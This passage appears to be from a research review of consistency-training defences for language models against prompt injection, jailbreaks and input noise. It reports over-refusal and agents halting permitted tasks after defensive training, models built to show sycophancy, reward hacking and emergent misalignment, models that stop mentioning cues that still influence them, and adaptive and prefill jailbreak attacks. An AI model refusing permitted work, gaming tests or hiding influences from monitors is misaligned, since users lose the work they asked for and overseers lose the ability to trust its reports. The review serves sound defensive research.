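RAISED also targets a failure that appears after SecAlign++ training. In one benchmark task, the user asks the agent to change a password, and a tool emails a verification code. The original Gemma reads the code and finishes the task. The SecAlign++ version stops and asks the user for the code, even though its instructions tell it to complete the task by itself.

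Dhouib and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training signal. Defensive training repeatedly penalises the model for following injected instructions in tool outputs but rarely rewards it for acting on legitimate ones, so the model can do well in training by treating tool outputs purely as information.

On seven example tasks with no injection, Gemma failed to finish four after SecAlign++ and all seven after supervised fine-tuning. On four such tasks, Nemotron failed two after SecAlign++ and all four after supervised fine-tuning. The original models and the RAISED versions completed every task. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so the counts don't show how common it is.

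This problem may explain why SecAlign++ looks harmless on other tests. On five tool-use benchmarks without attacks, Gemma averaged 56.8% before training, 58.7% after RAISED and 59.6% after SecAlign++. Performance fell after SecAlign++ on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which include tasks where a tool output reveals the next step.

RAISED's task generator produces many such cases. A tool's output may show that a step is missing, or an action that seemed finished may need a follow-up. Some of the legitimate guidance resembles an injection, so the model can't tell them apart by wording alone.

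### How much comes from the loss

To separate the effects of this data and the loss, Dhouib and colleagues retrained Gemma with different combinations of data and loss. Glaive is a public collection of synthetic tool-use conversations. The table shows task completion when there was no attack. The first five versions all had an ASR of 2.3% or less.

| Training data | Loss | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
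| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% |
| | DPO | 79.1% | 48.6% |
| | Forward KL | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| | Forward KL | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-generated, without the special cases | Forward KL | 80.8% | 56.7% |

Forward KL did better than DPO on both datasets, but the data explains most of RAISED's lead over SecAlign++. On AgentDojo, RAISED leads by 6.2 points. DPO on the self-generated runs recovers 4.9 of them, which leaves 1.3 for the loss. On AgentDyn, the data accounts for 10.0 points and the loss for 4.4. The 4.4-point gap is uncertain because scores varied by two to three points between training runs. Without the special cases, self-generated data was hardly better than Glaive.

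In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, the training data also mattered more than the KL term. Removing the KL term lowered accuracy on altered tool menus from 53.6% to 51.7%. Removing near-duplicate tools from the training menus lowered it to 48.1%.

### Adaptive attackers and feedback on single tokens

All of RAISED's results come from fixed attacks. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, which trains an attacker model against each defended model. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness.

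PISmith did produce usable results for Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*. As in Han and colleagues' on-policy training, a frozen copy with the clean prompt scores each token of the model's own answer. The feedback on a sampled token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$$

This estimates reverse KL from one token instead of the whole distribution. If the attacked model assigns a token 50% probability and the frozen copy assigns it 1%, the feedback is −3.9. An answer that does the user's task and then obeys the injection therefore gets strongly negative feedback mainly in its second part. DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning would evaluate the answer as a whole.

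Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with each method on the same 19,000 examples and gave the attacker ten attempts per question.

| Training | Questions with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (DPO) | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per answer | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% |

The reinforcement learning baseline also learned from fresh answers, so on-policy training alone can't explain SecOPD's result. Scoring each token against clean behaviour probably made much of the difference. However, PISmith failed against RAISED, so the 9.0% could partly reflect an attacker that had trouble learning. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, SecOPD's ASR was only slightly lower than Meta-SecAlign's, at 4.7% against 5.5%.

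Hong and colleagues tested whether matching the rest of the next-token distribution helps. Their method, ERASE, defends models that process images, audio and video against injections, such as text pasted onto a picture or speech inserted into a recording. The frozen copy of the model receives the same file with the injected region blanked out. The table gives Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on the user's question under attack.

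| Training signal | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.9% | 42.6% |
| Sampled token only | 53.1% | 44.1% |
| Whole distribution, reverse KL | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Whole distribution, forward KL | 60.1% | 54.1% |

All three trained versions blocked every attack, though the tests used only fixed attacks. They differed in how well they still performed the task. With reverse KL, using the whole distribution scored 5.7 points higher on audio and 7.2 higher on images than using only sampled tokens. The real benefit may be smaller, because SecOPD itself, which also scores only sampled tokens, reached 58.5% and 51.7% in the same paper.

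The trained model's error rate on ordinary speech recognition was 22.1% when the frozen copy received the original recording as its clean input, compared with 8.8% when it received a version with a silent gap. The original recording is shorter than the attacked one, so matching it may also have taught the model to ignore real differences in timing.

### Learning from answers given under attack

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains a model to resist jailbreaks using reverse KL. The student answers a request that contains a jailbreak attack. A frozen copy of the model, given the request without the attack, supplies a next-token distribution at each position in that answer, and training reduces the reverse KL between the student's distributions and the copy's. Only answers that a judge rates harmful count toward this loss. ASD also applies the same divergence to harmless requests, as a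 "clean anchor". After each round, Akhondzadeh and colleagues generate new attacks on the updated model.

The main baseline is Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which trains the model on fixed refusals to a broad range of attacks and also penalises recorded harmful answers. The test used 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. A request counted as broken if any of five attack methods succeeded.

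| Model | Training | Requests broken | MMLU accuracy | Safe requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| | DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| | ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| | DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| | ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

ASD stopped more attacks than DAT on both models and kept slightly more multiple-choice accuracy, but it had an advantage because its training attacks came from the same methods as the test attacks. The largest gap was on an attack that ASD had trained on, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. That attack succeeded on 35% of requests against DAT-trained Qwen and 3% against ASD-trained Qwen. On Llama, the frozen copy also received an instruction to refuse, so the training target wasn't just the model's usual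 behaviour on clean prompts.

The MMLU scores do not reflect a large increase in over-refusal. Qwen answered 84.0% of safe requests before training and 31.2% after ASD, below DAT's 50.0%. After ASD, it refused 68% of harmless questions that use a word like "kill" in an innocent sense, up from 8%. In some of these replies, Qwen calls the request inappropriate but then answers it.

The closest comparison with BCT is an extra experiment on Llama that replaced ASD's divergence with cross-entropy on the frozen copy's answer to the plain request. After one round with this version, 51% of harmful requests were broken and the model answered 40.4% of safe ones, compared with 98% and 75.6% for ASD. The cross-entropy version learned to refuse much faster. By its third round, only 2% of harmful requests were broken, but it answered just 3.6% of safe ones. The final ASD model answered 44.0% of safe requests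 with 8% of harmful ones broken, but it used a lower learning rate and an anchor that included safe requests resembling harmful ones. A fair comparison of the two losses would still require the same anchor and equal security.

### Recovery and the wording of refusals

Training the student on its own harmful answers should teach it to recover after it has started to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues started the model's response with up to 16 tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. On Qwen, explicit refusals were more common with ASD than with DAT at every length tested. When the DAT model didn't refuse, it usually produced broken text, such as endless repetition, and only occasionally a harmful answer.

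The advantage disappeared on Llama. After eight supplied tokens, both versions complied 9% of the time, and DAT refused explicitly more often (16% against 6%). In theory, ASD constrains recovery in the states the student reaches during training, but this result is little evidence that the constraint improved recovery on Llama.

The effect on wording was clearer. Among 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests, DAT-trained Qwen gave the same reply 99.66% of the time, while ASD-trained Qwen gave 99,981 different replies. DAT also made other refusals far less likely than they were in the original model, while ASD made them somewhat more likely. These results are expected because DAT rewards a fixed text and ASD matches a distribution over many possible refusals. But ASD preserves variety only if the reference model has it. When ASD training started from the DAT-trained model, 99.89% of the replies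 were still identical.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't test a version with forward KL or fixed answers. The results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show how much reverse KL or on-policy training contributed.

### Shifting positions instead of changing text

In *Shuffle the Context*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) change the position numbers of tokens but not the text. Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors used in attention by an angle that depends on each token's position. Li and colleagues pick a random point in a long text and add a random amount to every later position number, so the earlier text appears further away from the later tokens. A reverse KL loss then pulls the predictions with shifted positions toward the predictions with normal ones. The method has no frozen reference model,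 but ordinary next-token training on the unshifted text prevents collapse.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B was trained on texts of 64,000 tokens and tested on whether it could find and combine facts in texts of that length. Its average score was 69.3% after the full training and 57.3% after ordinary training. Results from an earlier checkpoint show what each part of the full training contributed.

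| Training | Score at the early checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.9% |
| Ordinary, also on shifted text | 56.5% |
| Forward KL | 57.8% |
| Reverse KL | 59.2% |

Training on shifted text alone accounts for 8.6 of the 11.3 points gained, and the reverse KL term accounts for the other 2.7. On four tests with short inputs, accuracy averaged 63.8%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary training. Each step took about 1.6 times as long as in ordinary training, but giving ordinary training the same total time did not make up the 11.3 points.

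### Forward or reverse KL

Reverse KL worked better in that experiment, but forward KL worked better in ERASE. Results are just as mixed in work on related problems, including *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to share personal information only where appropriate, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which teaches models new facts and tool use.

| Experiment | What the score measures | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
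|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, audio | User's question under attack | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| Hong and colleagues, images | User's question under attack | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Finding facts in long texts | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| *It Takes Two* | Useful information shared | 57.8% | 64.1% |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | New facts | 38.0% | 11.0% |
| *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Tool use | 66.3% | 55.7% |

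The largest gap plausibly arises because the gradient of reverse KL on a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives that token, so training barely raises the probability of an answer that starts near zero. New facts are an extreme case. Consistency training usually trains the model to do something it can already do, which may be why the gaps in the first three rows are small. But a strong attack can make a refusal very unlikely, and reverse KL would then lower the probability of the harmful tokens without directly raising the probability of the refusal.

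The direction of the KL divergence also affects how varied a model's predictions are. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL makes a student's predictions more spread out than the teacher's, while reverse KL tends to narrow them. The direction mattered more than whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), reverse KL gave higher average accuracy, but the narrower model could be a worse starting point for later reinforcement learning. In one case, the reverse KL model's mathematics score fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning, while the forward KL model's rose from about 40% to 45%.

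In *It Takes Two*, forward KL withheld slightly more private information than the narrowing objective (87.7% against 85.2%), though it also withheld more that the model should have shared. This is weak evidence against the idea that narrowing is safer because it removes rare bad answers. The method combines two teachers, so the result may not carry over to training with a single clean reference.

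### The missing comparison with hidden states

None of these experiments compares distribution matching with representation matching on the same model and training data. Hong and colleagues come closest by including ARGUS, a defence that steers hidden states while the model runs. ARGUS blocked nearly all the audio attacks, but the 3B model answered only 33.1% of users' questions correctly under attack, compared with 60.1% after ERASE. With ARGUS, the model's predictions also still depended heavily on the injection. The average divergence between predictions with and without the injected region was 6.26 with no defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. But ARGUS doesn't train the model to reproduce its clean hidden states, so we can infer little about ACT from its weakness.

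The direct tests are still the earlier ones by Yang and colleagues on noisy instructions and by Gautam and colleagues on prefill attacks. In the prefill attacks, there was nothing for a loss on the prompt's hidden states to correct.

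## Measurements inside the trained models

BCT and ACT protected Google's models against hints about equally well, but the two losses may still change a model in different ways. Researchers have examined the models' internal states to find out. Some experiments only compare these states, which can establish a correlation. Others test for a cause by changing a state while the model runs and observing whether the answer changes.

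### Copying clean activations into a perturbed run

Before ACT, Irpan and colleagues ran a causal test known as activation patching, in which they copied the model's internal states from a clean prompt into a run with a hint. Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time when they patched every layer, 65% when they patched only layer 20, and 49% without patching. They patched only the prompt, and the model then wrote its answer normally.

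A model with an ACT loss of zero would produce the clean states by itself, so overwriting all layers approximates perfect ACT training. This overwriting can't be used as a defence because it requires the clean version of every prompt.

The hint can still affect the answer when only layer 20 is overwritten. As the model generates text, it also attends to the prompt's states at lower layers, which still carry the hint's influence.

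Irpan and colleagues note that the remaining 14% may include questions the model simply got wrong, where it picked the suggested option by chance rather than by reading the hint again while answering. Ordinary mistakes alone would match the suggestion in roughly 13% of this model's answers, so they could explain nearly all of the 14%.

It is not entirely clear which positions the researchers overwrote. The paper says they patched every prompt position, with padding in front of the shorter prompt so that the lengths match. In a blog post on the same work, Irpan and colleagues say they patched only the suffix tokens that the two prompts share. Patching only the suffix would imitate ACT more closely, because it leaves the hint's own states in place, as ACT does, whereas patching every position would erase them.

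ACT training raised this model's avoidance rate to 64%, achieving about 41% of the improvement from patching all layers. Matching the clean states seems to be a good target that training only partly reached.

### Whether training on one loss lowers the other

If BCT and ACT led to the same solution, training on either loss should reduce both. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to resist hints. BCT increased the distance between the clean and perturbed activations, while ACT kept that distance small but barely lowered BCT's cross-entropy. Both methods made this model about equally resistant to hints, so the losses are good evidence that they achieved similar behaviour in different ways.

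However, the curves don't show how different the routes were. Cross-entropy averages over every token of the answer, and a hint may matter at only one of them. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an unavoidable average loss of 0.5, and the hint lowers the probability of the correct letter from 90% to 20%. This increases the loss by $\ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.5$ at that token, or by 0.015 on average. Removing the hint's entire effect would lower the average loss only from 0.515 to 0.500, which is easy to miss on a graph.

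The rise in activation distance is also ambiguous. ACT's loss measures the distance from the original model's clean states, so it includes any drift caused by fine-tuning, even drift unrelated to hints. Training a model on ordinary answers would have shown how much drift to expect.

Gautam and colleagues repeated the test on the same model with four losses and two random seeds. Training on ACT, MLPCT or AttCT also lowered the other two representation losses, while BCT mainly lowered its own. Some of this overlap follows from the architecture. Each layer computes its attention weights and MLP activations from the residual stream, so making the residual streams more similar tends to make the weights and activations more similar too.

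### A shared direction for three losses

Gautam and colleagues then compared the changes that each loss had made. They gave the original and trained versions of Gemma 3 4B the same 300 questions with hints, and recorded their internal states at the last prompt token. For each training method $m$, they calculated the average change

$$\Delta^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{(m)}(x) - h^{(\mathrm{base})}(x)\big]$$

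Here $h^{(m)}$ is a state in the trained model and $h^{(\mathrm{base})}$ is the same state in the original model. The cosine between two of these vectors is 1 if the methods moved the state in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they are partly opposed.

At layer 13, the changes from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. Two random 2,560-dimensional vectors usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. BCT's change had a cosine similarity near zero with the other three at layer 13, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the MLP output at layer 28.

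The three representation losses produced similar changes, which neither fine-tuning in general nor the size of the changes can explain. A control model trained on general instructions without a consistency loss changed in ways that had much less in common with these three. A second control, a random vector as long as the real changes, matched none of them.

These cosines are correlational, but the researchers also added each method's average change, one at a time, to the original model while it ran and observed how later layers responded. The changes from the three representation losses produced similar shifts. BCT's change produced different shifts, and the change from general instruction training resembled the others no more than a random vector did. This is the best evidence that the three losses share a pathway.

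Another intervention copied a single state from the ACT-trained model into the original model. The test used only questions that the original model had answered with the suggested wrong option and that a model trained with a representation loss had answered correctly. Copying the residual stream at layer 26 corrected 78% of the answers.

The 78% result shows that the correction has mostly taken place by layer 26, but not where it began. The paper takes this as a sign that the mechanism is concentrated in one place. But Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so three quarters of the computation is finished at layer 26, and the copied state may contain a decision that many earlier layers produced together. Copying the state after the last layer would transfer the whole decision in any model.

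Another test had an even more predictable result. The researchers added a method's change at one layer, then subtracted everything it had altered in the residual stream at a later layer. The effect on the answer disappeared for all four losses, including BCT, and the researchers concluded that all four act through the residual stream. But each layer of a transformer passes information to the next only through the residual stream. Removing the whole alteration therefore returns the model to its original state, so almost any intervention would give the same result.

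### Whether BCT found a different solution

BCT left the biased reasoning rate of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU almost unchanged, while the representation losses reduced it to below 0.04. In a blog post on the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues write that BCT "seems to find a different fix", but their results may simply mean that BCT found no fix on this model.

This would explain several of the differences. States copied from the BCT-trained model corrected few answers, as one would expect if that model still followed the hints. For each question, the researchers also measured how much each method's change increased the correct answer's lead over the suggested one. At layer 28, BCT's results were negatively correlated with those of the other three methods, meaning its change tended to help less on questions where the others helped more. BCT may have learned a different solution, but its change could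 equally have had no useful effect on how the model responds to hints.

The loss curves from Google's experiment don't have this problem, because BCT worked there. But they are correlational, and nobody has repeated the interventions on a model where both BCT and ACT succeeded. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a complete causal mechanism or show that the pattern holds for other threats and model families.

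### Attention during jailbreaks

The same paper reports experiments on untrained models that tested whether jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful request and toward the text around it. If they do, attention would be a natural quantity to match.

Gautam and colleagues tested this on 200 harmful requests with three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model, they kept only the requests it refused without the jailbreak text. The jailbreak text drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Other measures, such as how widely each head spread its attention, didn't distinguish the two outcomes either.

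This result doesn't rule out attention as a cause. All the attacked prompts shifted attention, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without the shift. AttCT, which trains the model to undo the shift, roughly halved the attack success rate on both Gemma 3 models.

In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 100 answers to a single attacked prompt. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state, could predict from the first few answer tokens whether Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B would comply. The prediction was much weaker for Mistral. All 100 runs had the same prompt, and so the same prompt states, and differed only in the words the model had already sampled. The probe may therefore have detected little more than whether the answer had begun with an apology.

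The third experiment switched off a few selected attention heads, which lowered compliance with new jailbreaks and left behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Weakening or strengthening the heads had small and inconsistent effects. Some heads evidently contribute to compliance, even though the overall attention pattern doesn't predict it.

### A refusal direction in reasoning models

The study that trained adaptive attackers against ACT and BCT also examined how ACT had changed its five reasoning models. At each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the ACT-trained and original models' states just before the reasoning begins. They then added the resulting direction to the original model or subtracted it from the ACT-trained one.

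On Qwen3-8B, this almost swapped the two models' behaviour. Without any intervention, the original model refused about 1% of jailbreaks and the ACT-trained model refused 96%. The table gives refusal rates at the strongest setting the researchers considered usable for each model.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused, direction added to original | Jailbreaks refused, direction subtracted from ACT model | Harmless prompts refused, direction added to original |
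|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 0% | 56% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72% | 5% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 34% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | Not usable | Not usable |

This is strong causal evidence that much of ACT's defence in the two Qwen models lies along a single direction. The evidence for the other three models is partial. Many of Phi's responses were empty, which makes its figures unreliable. On Gemma, adding the direction raised refusals from 7% to 34%, but subtracting it didn't weaken the defence. On GPT-OSS-20B, only the first test gave meaningful output.

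The direction also made models refuse harmless prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B, the setting that stopped nearly all jailbreaks made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts. The effect was fairly selective on the original Qwen3-8B, which at half strength refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. None of the three tests compared the direction with a random one of the same size, so some of these refusals could come from disturbing the model in general.

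Earlier research had found that a single direction often controls refusal in ordinary chat models, so ACT may have strengthened a mechanism the models already had. The researchers did not run the same test on a direction from BCT, so the experiment doesn't show whether BCT relies on the same direction.

### Replacing the chain of thought

Another experiment on the same models does compare the two losses. The researchers collected jailbreaks that had worked on each original model, along with the reasoning that led it to comply. They then gave each defended model this reasoning in place of its own, so it wrote only the final answer.

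After ACT training, all five models refused at least 98% of the time. After BCT training, most of them complied, often following the supplied reasoning to a harmful answer. The intervention changed only the reasoning, so it shows that refusals after BCT depended heavily on the model's own safe reasoning, while refusals after ACT did not.

ACT also remained effective in two harder versions of the test on Qwen3-8B. When the researchers left the supplied reasoning unfinished, the model continued it for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and it refused 95% of the time. When they also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, the model refused all 82 prompts.

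ACT's loss doesn't guarantee this persistence, which probably occurs because every later token can attend to the states that ACT changed. BCT's training answers, by contrast, included no examples of the model recovering from reasoning that favours compliance.

The result seems to conflict with Gautam's experiments, where ACT gave almost no protection against prefill attacks. This is probably because a plain prefill attack leaves the prompt clean, so nothing in it triggers the change the model learned through ACT. Here, the attack combined a jailbreak in the prompt with the supplied text.

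### Typos inside the model

Nobody has yet made comparable measurements on models trained for consistency under typos, but studies of models without this training show what it would have to change.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons and attention heads that become more active when the input contains typos (*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*). They conclude that neurons in the early and late layers can repair a typo using the nearby text, while those in the middle layers are mainly responsible for repairs that use the wider context. The same neurons and heads also help the model understand ordinary text.

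If models repair typos gradually across layers, a loss that matches every layer pushes early layers to match the clean states before the model has finished the repair. Changing the neurons that repair typos could also affect clean inputs. Both are possible reasons for a representation loss to work less well on typos than on hints, but no experiment has tested them.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies typing errors in Korean, where each written syllable combines several letters. A single wrong key can produce a different valid syllable or break the syllable apart. When errors affected 25% of the syllables in exam questions, the models' accuracy fell by up to 10 points.

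The researchers asked whether typos simply put a model into the state it is in when it doesn't know the answer. At one layer of each model, they calculated two directions from average states at the last prompt token:

$$d_{\mathrm{wrong}} = \mu_{\mathrm{wrong}} - \mu_{\mathrm{correct}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{typo}} = \mu_{\mathrm{typo}} - \mu_{\mathrm{correct}}$$

The averages $\mu_{\mathrm{correct}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ cover clean questions that the model answers correctly and incorrectly, respectively, and $\mu_{\mathrm{typo}}$ covers questions with typos. Questions with typos shifted along a direction separate from the wrong-answer direction, even when the model answered them correctly.

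A linear probe could also detect a kind of typo it had not seen in training, on a different set of questions. Lee and Lee measured this with AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random question with a typo higher than a random clean one. AUROC averaged between 0.905 and 0.943 across four models, where guessing would give 0.5. Letters in the wrong order were easiest to detect, and missing final consonants were usually the hardest. Removing spaces left a much weaker trace and hardly affected accuracy.

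These results are all correlational, since Lee and Lee never removed the shift to see whether accuracy recovered. But they show that a model can answer correctly despite a large internal difference. A representation loss would penalise that difference anyway, whereas an output loss would penalise it only if it affected the prediction.

The difference may even be useful. Lee and Lee use the probe to decide when a model should reason step by step. This recovers much of the accuracy gained by always reasoning step by step, with less computation. Training that made the two states identical would remove the signal the probe uses.

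### When internal and output measures disagree

*How Perturbations Propagate* compares output and internal measures across six kinds of noise in small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. One output measure is the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the texts a model generates from clean and noisy inputs. The other is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 model with 30% noise. On clean text, that model's negative log-likelihood was 3.9.

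| Noise | Difference in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

The most damaging type of noise differed even between the two output measures. Random characters changed the generated text most, while random tokens raised the negative log-likelihood most. The internal measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry of two sets of hidden states. By CKA, random characters and typos changed the hidden states most, and shuffling changed them comparatively little.

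The disagreement between CKA and negative log-likelihood is less certain than it looks, because typos and random characters change how the text splits into tokens, and CKA then compares positions that no longer correspond. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens the same, and of those two, random tokens are worse on both measures.

A comparison between model families avoids the alignment problem. Random tokens changed the local geometry of hidden states more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but raised the GPT-2 models' negative log-likelihood by 0.86 less. This evidence is also only suggestive, because the families use different tokenizers, which makes their likelihoods hard to compare.

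The paper also measures the causal effect of each attention head in GPT-2 by patching, which replaces the head's output on noisy text with its output on clean text. Patching heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to recovered more of the lost likelihood, with rank correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. These are correlations across 144 heads, and the paper says they don't prove that copying is responsible.

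Internal and output measures did agree on deliberate attacks. When the researchers chose replacement tokens to do the most damage, the negative log-likelihood reached 11.0, compared with 8.5 for random replacements at the same positions. The geometry of the hidden states also moved further from that of the clean inputs.

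## Failures when the clean behaviour is a bad target

Both families of loss rely on the model's response to the clean prompt being worth copying. Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but teaches no new good behaviour. If the clean response is bad, or is right only for the clean prompt, lowering the loss can make the model worse.

### Training models that already misbehave

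Africa and Mani made models misbehave on purpose and then applied consistency training. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. Fine-tuning gave each copy one of four failures:

- Sycophancy. The model trained on about 20 problems about greatest common divisors, where it confirmed a user's correct answer. The test used wrong answers.
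- Reward hacking. The model cheated on tasks, for example by writing a program that contained the expected test results.
- Emergent misalignment. After training on risky financial advice, the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- Spurious correlation. The model treated the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign that the review was positive.

The experiment compared ACT, BCT and five methods in which a model labels its own training data. In one, the model picks its most confident answer out of three, and in another it revises its draft. All five train the model to agree with its other attempts rather than with its response to a clean version of the prompt.

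Across all seven methods, consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%, but sycophancy in only 25%. Spurious correlation fell in half the runs, as it would by chance. The average changes from the five self-labelling methods were mostly modest. For sycophancy, they ranged from −1.7 to +7.8 points, from an average starting rate of 78%.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement strengthens stable behaviours and weakens unstable ones. In their view, sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking because agreeing with the user works on any prompt, while cheating takes a different form in each task. As evidence, they report that labels from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models, not one model's responses to different versions of a prompt. The pattern also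 changed with scale. In ten runs on the 70B models, reward hacking never fell and rose by 23 points on average.

Some of the improvement was unrelated to consistency. A control that trained each model on its own most likely answers, without selecting or revising them, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. It left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7), while the five self-labelling methods raised sycophancy by 4.1 points on average. Selecting or revising answers therefore probably contributed to the rise, although most of those methods also sampled more randomly than the control.

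### Outputs and hidden states in the same experiment

The next table compares ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each method and failure. The changes are in percentage points.

| Failure | Average rate before | Change, ACT | Change, BCT | Runs improved, ACT | Runs improved, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −55.2 | −48.5 | 20 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −17.2 | −17.5 | 19 | 19 |
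| Spurious correlation | 40% | +9.5 | −13.2 | 6 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +18.8 | +10.0 | 2 | 7 |

The two losses had opposite average effects only on spurious correlation, where neither effect was statistically significant. Sycophancy rose after training with either loss, but only ACT's increase was consistent enough across runs to be significant. The 20 runs include five random seeds per model, so they cover only a few models.

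This is weak evidence about matching outputs versus matching representations, because both losses act on the prompt. According to the paper's appendix, "BCT" here matches next-token distributions over the prompt's shared suffix instead of training on a sampled answer.

The trained models also seem to have been badly damaged. They averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, when guessing gives 25%. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, BCT models averaged 1.5%, far below guessing, so they probably seldom gave a readable answer. A model in that state can't cheat effectively either, which could explain much of the fall in reward hacking. The appendix describes no frozen reference model, so the models may have partly collapsed. (The self-labelling methods score about 52% on MMLU in one table, but a breakdown of the same runs by model gives averages between 25% and 42%.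 The damage relative to those methods is therefore uncertain.)

The clean and perturbed prompts in the example pairs are different questions. The clean sycophancy prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the perturbed one suggests 14 as the answer and asks whether that is right. Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to clean answers that were already sycophantic. This explanation may apply to the self-labelling methods, but the clean prompt in this example contains no opinion to agree with.

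Consistency training can help a misaligned model if its clean behaviour is still good. In Gautam and Shah's work on trigger prompts, BCT took its targets from answers given without the trigger. After BCT, even the most effective remaining trigger, the prompt telling the models to be evil, produced misaligned answers only about 11% to 17% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for the original models, which had none of this training.

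### A bias the model stops mentioning

A correct clean answer can also be a bad target, because it never mentions the cue. If a user argues for a wrong option, a useful response might explain why the argument fails, but BCT discourages this. The model may then not mention the argument even when the argument still influences its answer.

Imran and colleagues tested for this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B to resist short arguments for a wrong option. They then tested both models with these arguments and five other cues on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The other cues included a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation and a black square next to the correct option in every example.

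The experiment measured how often adding a cue switched the model's answer to the suggested option and, on the questions where it did, how often the response mentioned the cue. The table compares BCT with rate matching, which matches only how often the model picks the suggested option.

| Model | Training | Follows trained cue | Follows other cues | Mentions trained cue | Mentions other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
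| GPT-OSS-20B | BCT | Less | No significant change | Less | Less |
| | Rate matching | Less | Less | Less | More |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BCT | Less | Less | Less | Less |
| | Rate matching | Less | Less | No significant fall | No significant fall |

BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT-OSS-20B. BCT made that model follow its own planted answers more often, which cancelled out gains elsewhere.

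The share of switched answers that mention the cue is an imperfect measure of hiding, because some answers switch by chance. Imran and colleagues sampled one response to each version of a question, and the untrained models answered only 11% to 13% of clean questions correctly. For example, if the cue causes 20 switches, 16 of which mention it, and another 10 switches are accidental, 2 of which mention it, the mention rate is 60%. If training then removes 15 of the switches caused by the cue, and the model mentions the cue as often as before in each type of switch, the rate falls to 40%.

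Llama's results make this an unlikely explanation for the difference between the methods. Both methods reduced Llama's switching on the other cues by about the same amount, but only BCT significantly reduced how often it mentioned cues. A control trained on clean prompts and clean answers kept mentioning cues at close to the original rate, so the consistency objective caused the drop in mentions. The measure counts vague references to a cue, which a human or automated monitor might miss.

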